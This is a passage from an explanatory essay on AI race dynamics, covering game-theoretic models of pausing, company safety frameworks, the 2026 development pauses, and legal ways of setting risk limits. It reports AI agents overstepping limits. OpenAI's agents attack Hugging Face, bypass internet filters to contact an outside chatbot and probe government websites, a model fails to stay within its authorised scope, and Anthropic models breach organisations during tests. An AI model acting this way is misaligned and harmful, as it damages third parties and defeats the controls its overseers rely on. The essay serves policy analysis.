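Pacing fails however short the delay if the hazard is below the lower cut-off, and can survive any delay if it is above the upper one. Between the two, the longest delay that pacing can survive rises with the hazard. With the numbers used above, it is about eight months at a hazard of 9% a year, 16 months at 10% and five and a half years at 15%. Hidden progress therefore does most damage when the case for pacing is already weak. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms may benefit from committing to this.

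These delays are probably too generous. In the model, a hidden system is harmless until it is deployed, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The model also has no point at which one side wins the race. If a secret lead could win it outright, as Ash fears, the cheated side could not retaliate by racing, and even a short delay might be too long.

In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again, partial transparency may be worse than either more or less transparency. If firms are too slow to notice that a rival has stopped, both may race until catastrophe is certain. But if they notice fairly quickly, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, which can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once. Very fast detection restores that equilibrium.

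### Four situations for two states

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and a moratorium. Four variables decide what happens:

- the capability gap between the states;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against a safe win worth 1;
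- technological uncertainty, which makes a lead a less reliable guide to who will win.

Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing carries none. The 15% is a judgement based on the surveys of researchers discussed earlier. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

In *Preemption*, both states race. In *Trust*, both would pause if they could count on each other to do the same, but it is also stable for both to race. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause. The values of C below come from their formulas and assume a winner-take-all race with low uncertainty.

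| Situation | States are level | One state is well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Subversion | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Safe Harmony | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

"Well ahead" here means that the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Such a lead lowers the cost at which both states pause, because the leader is willing to pause first and its rival then has less to fear. More uncertainty also helps, and doubling it lowers the cut-offs for evenly matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

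These results depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk. If racing gave the same advantage in speed but carried only a 5% risk, level states would need a C of 6.8 before a mutual pause became stable, and a C of 32 before it became the only outcome.

### When the two sides see different dangers

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same risks and rewards, and Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as an objective fact. Both papers leave the effect of differing beliefs or payoffs to later work, so the following is inference from their formulas and those of Fudenberg and Koh.

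Suppose two evenly matched states have the values used earlier for governments that hate their rivals. One values catastrophe at −900 and has an enmity of 0.5, which gives a C of 1. The other holds the impersonal view and has an enmity of 0.005, which gives a C of 199. They agree that racing carries a 15% risk, but the first races whatever its rival does, and the second pauses whatever its rival does. The racing state wins 82% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 12%, compared with 15% if both had raced. The cautious state has given up most of its chance of winning for a small gain in safety, which is worthwhile by its own values.

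A moderately cautious state, with a C of 5, would pause if its rival did. Against the first state, which doesn't pause, it races too. The risk goes back up to 15%, and the less cautious side's values determine what both sides do.

Different beliefs about risk can have the same effect. Suppose both states have a C of 5, but one thinks racing carries a 15% risk and the other thinks 5%. The first would join a mutual pause because it needs a C of only 1.6 to do so, while the second would not because it needs a C of 6.8.

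Firms can also fall into different regions. Suppose, in the earlier example, that one firm believes the hazard is 25% a year and the other believes it is 5%. The cautious firm holds back while it is ahead, and the confident firm overtakes it. From then on, the cautious firm's restraint does not reduce the hazard, which depends only on the more advanced firm, so it may as well race to stay close behind. An observer who saw both firms racing might wrongly conclude that neither was worried.

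### What the cautious side can learn from its rival

A rival's racing is weak evidence of what it wants, because even a rival that would like to stop may race for fear of being left behind. Suppose the cautious side starts out 50% sure that its rival would hold back in return. If that kind of rival still races 80% of the time out of fear, and any other kind always races, seeing the rival race lowers the estimate only to 44%.

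Public statements may reveal even less. Hassabis's answer in January fits a trust dilemma, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could honestly have given the same answer, because it also prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. Unlike a company in a trust dilemma, it would keep racing once the others had paused.

A better test is to slow down briefly, in a way the rival can see, and watch whether it follows. Suppose a willing rival would follow 90% of the time and an unwilling one 10%. If the cautious side starts out 50% confident that its rival is willing, it should be 90% confident if the rival follows and 10% if it doesn't. But the cautious side loses some of its lead by running the test, and an unwilling rival could pass by slowing only its visible work. The cautious side also can't tell from the test why a rival refuses. As with the unilateralist's curse, it has reason to revise its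 own estimate of the danger only if the refusal was based on a lower one.

Sometimes the cautious side trusts its rival too little to try holding back. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm's rival might be a type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh treat the type that never stops as irrational, but a rational firm that saw almost no danger could behave the same way.

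### Whether rising fear is enough

How dangerous AI must seem before rivals hold back voluntarily depends on what they count as a loss. For firms that count only profits, the danger must seem very high. In the example, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 8% a year, or 55% over ten years, whereas the median AI researcher puts the danger at 10% with no time limit. A government that considers catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good would reach a trust dilemma at 10%. One that takes the impersonal view would have reached it at a much lower risk.

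Reaching a trust dilemma would not stop a race already under way, since racing is still the best response to a rival that races. For restraint to become the only stable outcome, states must fear catastrophe much more. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the loss from a catastrophe must be more than five times as high to make restraint the only stable outcome between evenly matched states as to make a mutual pause possible. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

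Roussel and colleagues believe perception is moving in this direction. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and a statement two months later in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. President Biden then signed an order on AI safety, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's safety summit, and several governments set up AI safety institutes.

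This shows that the subject reached governments quickly. It is much weaker evidence that governments now think catastrophe is worse *relative to losing the race*, which is what matters in the model. A government can open a safety institute and still race, and governments also see more to gain from winning than they did before. In November 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 also stressed American leadership.

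The repeated surveys by AI Impacts are better evidence of a trend. Researchers' median estimate doubled from 5% to 10% in about a year. If states adopted those figures and racing still gave the same speed advantage, the cost needed for a mutual pause between evenly matched states would fall from 6.8 to 2.9. But researchers don't decide whether their country races, and nobody has a comparable series of estimates for the leaders of the United States or China.

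Restraint between rivals depends on how worried the least worried capable rival is, and none of this evidence measures that. If one side is very worried and the other is not, the less worried side races, and most of the danger remains. Knowing the average level of worry would therefore not be enough, and greater alarm among people who are already cautious would change little.

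## How companies set and revise their own risk limits

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework listing capabilities that would make a model dangerous. Each company tests its new models for these capabilities. If a model has one, the company must put certain safeguards in place before deciding whether to go ahead with the model.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, might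 be that capable. OpenAI confirmed that it was in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, with added safeguards.

A group of OpenAI's safety managers reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, and under the 2025 framework the board can reverse their decision.

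### Limits in words and limits in numbers

None of the six frameworks below states the highest probability of catastrophe its developer would accept. The six are OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, and the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with the consultancy Concordia AI.

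| Developer and edition | Limit | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all its researchers, or has doubled the pace of AI progress | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical capability | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk, even during development |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Critical capability levels, such as serious help with a mass-casualty attack | Apply security and deployment measures that internal councils approve |
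| Meta, February 2025 | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack | Stop development |
| xAI, August 2025 | The model answers 1 in 20 restricted requests, or lies half the time on a test of honesty | Stay below these rates when deploying |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | "Red lines" that mark intolerable risk | Suspend development or deployment |

xAI comes closest to a numerical limit, but its numbers describe how a model behaves in tests. A model that answers one dangerous request in twenty would answer at least one of fourteen attempts about half the time, if each attempt had an independent chance. How much danger that adds depends on how many people are trying and what they can do with the answer.

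Wording such as "sufficiently minimize" leaves the people who apply it to choose the risk tolerance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty and says that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments in these assessments.

For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They must explain in regular Risk Reports whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. The threshold formula rests on the same comparison, but nothing requires them to count every bystander's loss in full. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must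 both approve the report.

Even a precise capability threshold requires judgement. Anthropic treats AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the rate of progress. If AI systems normally became nine times more powerful in a year, by a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, a doubled rate would make them 81 times more powerful. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI would not meet the second test if it were merely preventing a slowdown.

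### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was stricter than its third. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first policy as saying it "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. The second version, in October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with promises that depend on what competitors do.

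Anthropic argued in its new policy that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the careless ones would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this was likely enough to prepare for, but did not claim that it had already happened.

The July version requires a delay in two situations, both concerning models that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

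- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither situation applies when one capable rival is careless. Uncertainty also makes delay less likely. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors and is 90% sure of each one's safeguards. If its doubts are independent, it can be only 59% sure of all five. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

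*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, reports that its authors' first reaction was rather negative, but also that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. Anthropic gave up a promise about more dangerous models. For example, it now recommends a demanding security standard against theft of model weights for the whole industry, without promising to meet it alone.

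Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had pushed for the change for about a year and thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He accepts that Anthropic had let people think of the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", but disputes that the company ever intended to pause unilaterally. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that Anthropic could have made the policy conditional on other companies from the start. A footnote in the 2024 policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another leading developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 rewrite turned this narrow exception into the general approach.

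The rewrite also came at an awkward time. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, the company had decided two weeks earlier that its newest model did not cross the old threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and more subjective. Karnofsky's year of work suggests that the change was not a sudden response to that model, but a company is hardly bound by a limit that it can rewrite as it gets close.

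OpenAI has also revised its limits as its models have advanced. In April 2025, it loosened them by no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). By August 2026, it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching the highest thresholds, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). This time it was tightening the limits, with new requirements that included stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards.

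### How a careless rival's standards spread

Other frameworks contain similar clauses. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. Meta's limit depends on rivals even without such a clause, because a model can't "uniquely" enable an attack that another developer's model already makes possible.

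Suppose three companies would accept risks of 1%, 5% and 20% if they had no rivals. The 20% company releases a system with a 15% risk. The 5% company invokes its rival clause and accepts 12%, which is still safer than its rival. The 1% company now has two less careful competitors and may accept 10% for the same reason. If so, the boldest company's release has led the other two to take more risk, though none of the three has changed its view of what would be acceptable without rivals.

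A company that judges only the risk it adds can also overlook the total. If each of five companies adds an independent 2% risk that it considers tolerable, together they create a 9.6% risk. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other developers pose similar risks, but disclosure does not oblige it to stop.

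The argument against pausing alone is strongest when rivals are much less careful. Suppose two companies are equally likely to be first to build a very powerful system, and only the first system matters. The careful company's system would carry a 5% risk and its careless rival's 20%, so the overall risk is 12.5%. If the careful company drops out, the risk rises to 20%. But if its own system actually carries an 18% risk, dropping out raises the overall risk by only one point, from 19% to 20%. Any company can make this argument, and each has an incentive to believe it is the careful one.

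In Gan's model, by contrast, one lab's restraint reduces the danger, because all the labs are equally careful, each adds to the danger, and the others slow down when one stops competing hard. Whether a lone pause helps therefore depends on how much less careful the other developers are and how they respond.

A company that keeps developing AI may also make its rivals speed up. Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on others to copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers that when job candidates praise one of Anthropic's practices, competitors often become more interested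 in it. That is plausible for practices that help with recruitment, but much less plausible for a long pause in development.

Conditional promises can spread caution too. If every leading developer had strong safeguards, Anthropic's clause would require the company to match them. In a trust dilemma, such promises could help all the developers stop, but one developer's refusal is enough to prevent this.

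### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI's restrictions began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the first two pauses in the table below. Both concern either reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, or running models in research. In both settings, models can cause harm before release.

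| Date in 2026 | What stopped | Trigger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face attack | Some work resumed under new controls, after separate checks |
| By 18 August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks | The attack, and early evidence that Astra was Critical | Training resumed, but the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
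| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents getting past internet restrictions | OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in added safeguards |
| September | OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI still cited it as a model it was holding back on 18 November |
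| November | Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | Start moved to January, with a further delay possible |

Reports differ on what triggered the September pause. Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that bypassed an internet filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

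These pauses were partial. In August, OpenAI prioritized moving safety research into its new, more secure environments while many other Astra experiments waited. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that models must now pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before release to customers. The company also trains its frontier models without live internet access.

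Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

Anthropic's November delay of model training lasted at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. However, Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, and released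 Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

### Calls to slow down together

In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly. One of his reasons was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He expected progress to seem fast even after a slowdown.

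Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI. But ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Critics outside the companies warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms.

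Support from executives did not settle the argument among their employees. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a few days before Amodei's essay appeared. He and worried colleagues who stayed may tolerate the same level of risk and disagree only about whether they can reduce the danger more from inside the company.

By late November, both companies were asking for common rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said these limits could rise as safeguards improve. They complained that OpenAI had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs met comparable standards, and that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece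 of text. Before passing the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can monitor its models reliably. The proposal built on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

OpenAI published its own perplexity results as a first step, despite their value to competitors. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it may be easier to compare than a phrase such as "strong argument". But two models with the same perplexity can still differ in how they use tools or respond to supervision, so OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests.

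Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers can change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice. Mowshowitz thinks this puts too much faith in careful engineering. They disagree about what a delay can achieve, so they could support different policies even if they had the same risk tolerance.

### What a pause reveals

A delay is worth its cost if it reduces the risk enough. Let the risk fall from p to q during the delay, and let c be the cost of waiting. With B and L as before, waiting is better when

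(p − q)(B + L) > c

Suppose a company values success at +100 and catastrophe at −900, and would lose 5 by delaying six weeks. It should wait if the delay reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.5 percentage points. If it would lose only 0.5, a reduction of more than 0.05 points is enough. A company that values catastrophe at −99,900 would wait for a reduction of more than 0.005 points, even if it lost 5 by waiting. An outsider who sees only the pause can't tell whether the company fears catastrophe more, expects safety work to achieve more, or loses little by waiting.

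Law and reputation can make it easier for a company to wait, or harder to carry on. After its agents had broken into another company, OpenAI had reason to fear lawsuits and lost customers even if it gave no weight to human extinction. By Amodei's account, no incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, so the delay is somewhat better evidence of caution. But Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that they rose 5% on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but investors did not visibly punish the delay.

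Comparing decisions within one company is more informative. OpenAI released Astra in early September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. Its values are unlikely to have changed much in that time, so the different decisions probably reflect the newer model's test results, greater public scrutiny, or both. If the test results were decisive, evidence can stop a release, but how much risk OpenAI would accept is still unknown.

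Anthropic's example gives a rough idea of how much stricter a company's limits might be if its rivals had to adopt them too. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. Some of the difference may be ordinary caution about a new procedure, since Anthropic describes its voluntary steps as experiments. Amodei also argues that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public.

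## How national law chooses one limit for everyone

When companies write their own safety frameworks, each chooses its own limit on risk. A national law can replace these with a single limit, but the people it covers disagree about what that limit should be, and a catastrophe would harm those who rejected the risk as well as those who accepted it.

In a hypothetical country of 100 citizens, 40 would accept at most a 0.1% risk of catastrophe to obtain transformative AI, 35 would accept up to 1%, and 25 would accept up to 10%. The company that wants to build it would accept 20%. The limit the country sets depends on how it makes the decision.

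| Way of choosing | Whose values count | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the company free | The company's | 20% |
| Majority vote | The middle voter's | 1% |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Everyone's, added together | 0.23% |
| Consent of every citizen | The most cautious citizens' | 0.1% |
| Licensing body | The officials', within the wording of the law | Whatever they judge reasonable |
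| Liability after harm | The company's, plus the courts' view of what each injury is worth | Depends on how much the company can pay |
| Numerical standard | Those of whoever chose the number | Fixed in advance |

A vote settles on 1% because 60 citizens would accept that much and only 25 would accept more. Cost-benefit analysis gives a lower figure because it also counts how much each person stands to lose. If success is worth 1 to everyone, the three groups put the loss at 999, 99 and 9, which averages 436.5, so the threshold is 1/437.5. (This again assumes that a gain of 1 means the same to each person.)

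A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who hear evidence before they vote. Its result should be close to that of an ordinary vote unless the evidence or discussion changes what its members want. In both kinds of vote, people would have to decide what level of risk is acceptable. If they vote on a particular project instead, the result also depends on how dangerous they think the project is.

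### Numerical limits in other industries

Under American aviation rules, the probability of a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should be at most one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year would then expect one such failure a century. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if a member of the public has more than a one in 10,000 chance a year of dying because of it, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million. Where regulators use two limits like this, they usually require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

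*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how regulators set such limits. Some looked at risks people already accept, such as those of driving. A few compared costs and benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries or countries, so the people who live under a limit may never have discussed the values behind it.

The limits also vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Britain's limit for transporting dangerous substances is a yearly probability of one in a million, while Switzerland's limit for fixed installations and tunnels is one in 100 billion. The activities themselves may explain some of this 100,000-fold difference, but AI regulators have no standard figure to adopt.

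### Why these numbers fit AI poorly

AI researchers' median estimate of 10%, spread evenly over a century, is about 0.1% a year. That is ten times the level that British nuclear regulators consider unacceptable for a single plant, although the researchers' figure also includes disempowerment that people survive. If a government applied the nuclear limit to AI and accepted the researchers' estimate, it would have to stop development.

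However, a regulator could not check whether a developer met such a limit. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million a year would take about three million years of operation without a catastrophe. Engineers in other industries can estimate such small risks by combining the measured failure rates of separate parts, but nobody has comparable rates for the ways an AI system might escape human control.

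The regulator would have to rely on expert judgement, and experts disagree too much to give it a clear answer. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among specialists, so whether AI met a 1% limit would depend on which group the regulator asked. A fixed limit also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps. One might estimate how much a model helps an attacker obtain a biological weapon, and another how much it helps the attacker release it.

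Another problem is that limits for different types of risk add up, so ten limits of 0.1% allow a total of about 1%. American regulators of rocket launches used to limit each of three dangers to 30 in a million, then replaced those limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. For AI, nobody has a complete list of the dangers to add up.

The harm from AI also crosses borders. American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. An AI system can do harm anywhere, and most of the people exposed to it cannot vote in the country that sets the limit. If officials value every life equally, counting the deaths of 8 billion people instead of 340 million Americans makes the loss about 24 times as large and lowers the threshold by nearly the same factor.

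Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, developers should use risk limits to help decide which capabilities require precautions, but should not rely on those limits alone. Two years later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers still mostly used capabilities as a stand-in for risk. Many also measured only the risk that a model adds to a baseline, and they chose different baselines. If a company may make each new model 10% riskier than its previous one, ten releases can raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level without breaking the rule.

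Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to cases where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. Maritime regulators, for example, estimated an industry's benefits from company revenue. That method would leave out much of the value of AI's scientific discoveries, which are among the main reasons for wanting AI.

### Liability, insurance and earlier penalties

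Liability leaves the decision to the company and makes it pay for any harm afterwards. The government then does not need to estimate the danger, because a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to estimate the danger carefully itself.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion expects to earn $10 billion from a release, and a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would accept a chance of disaster of up to 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. But it can lose only the $100 billion it has, so it would accept up to 10/110, or about 9%. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company no further reason to avoid extinction, because no victims would be left to sue and no court would be left to hear them.

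Compulsory insurance would make the company pay before a disaster. If it had to insure against $1 trillion of damage, a fair premium at a 1% risk would be $10 billion, all of its expected gain. Its threshold would fall to about 0.9%. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's safeguards. But insurers would have no past catastrophes to base their premiums on, and a single disaster could bankrupt them too. Legislators would also have to decide how much cover to require, which would largely determine how much risk the company accepts.

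Fines for near misses would work even for dangers that nobody would survive, because the government can collect them before a disaster happens. Suppose there are 1,000 serious escapes from containment for every $10 trillion disaster. A fine of $10 billion per escape would then charge companies for the full harm they risk. However, the true ratio is unknown, and such large fines would tempt companies to hide escapes or avoid looking for them, so outside inspectors would have to do the looking.

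Existing penalties are much smaller. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The act gives victims no new right to sue. It fines companies for failing to meet its requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, and the fines don't depend on the size of the catastrophe a company risks.

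Lawmakers have made more progress on finding out about near misses. Developers covered by the RAISE Act must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and a deadline of this kind would not have started until then. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has four definitions of a critical incident. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of them require no harm, including one that covers losing control of a model. But the bill does not cover risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

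### What current rules require

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Limit on acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act binding, code voluntary | Companies that sign the code write and justify their own |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish their own |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers publish their own |
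| Chinese rules on generative AI | In force | Pass rates for content, but no limit for catastrophe |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No release at an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Amended before taking effect | The same |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs must set out and justify its criteria for an acceptable risk. If a model does not meet them, the company must add safeguards and assess it again. It must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders have any say in whether it proceeds, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. The company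 proposes the limit, and officials can challenge it if they find it too loose.

The American state laws define how bad an outcome must be, but not what probability of it is too high. Under California's definition, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. Each large developer publishes its own thresholds, which can be very loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 3% for how well it had defined its risk tolerance, and called its promises to reach an "acceptable" level of risk vague and discretionary.

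California and New York both came close to a stricter rule. In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed it and cut the maximum fines by 90%. These bans also set no numerical limit, but a court could have overruled a developer's judgement of which risks were unreasonable. Neither final law requires outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, although California's policy group had recommended them. New York's financial regulator may still add reporting requirements, which would make that state's rules somewhat stricter.

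China sets a numerical limit on prohibited content in AI answers, but it has no equivalent test for loss of control. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of prohibited content, such as calls to overthrow the state. This shows that a government can enforce a numerical limit when it can measure the harm by reading the answers.

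On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Trump called this "self-policing". The Accord has no penalties and, as Gan points out, no limit on speed.

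The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company that intended to accept a 20% risk of catastrophe could therefore pass the audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a common testing method. Audits can still reveal that a company is taking more risk than it intended, which would have been useful to OpenAI in July.

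### Whether the public or experts should choose

Cremer and Kemp think it is very dangerous to give a tiny minority special influence over the fate of humanity. They argue that relying on a single moral theory is risky because every theory sometimes gives answers that seem clearly mistaken, and that asking more people helps guard against those mistakes. They do not claim that an unrepresentative moral view must be wrong.

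Cremer and Kemp also give examples of values affecting advice that looks technical. Ord ranks AI as the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years but, by their account, recommends research to make it safe rather than a delay or a ban. They observe that researchers in the field are often more willing to stop dangerous work in biology than in AI, and suspect that this is because AI is central to the future many of them want. They also cite Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as a defence against catastrophe. Some people would accept that protection, while others would fear a police state more than the catastrophe.

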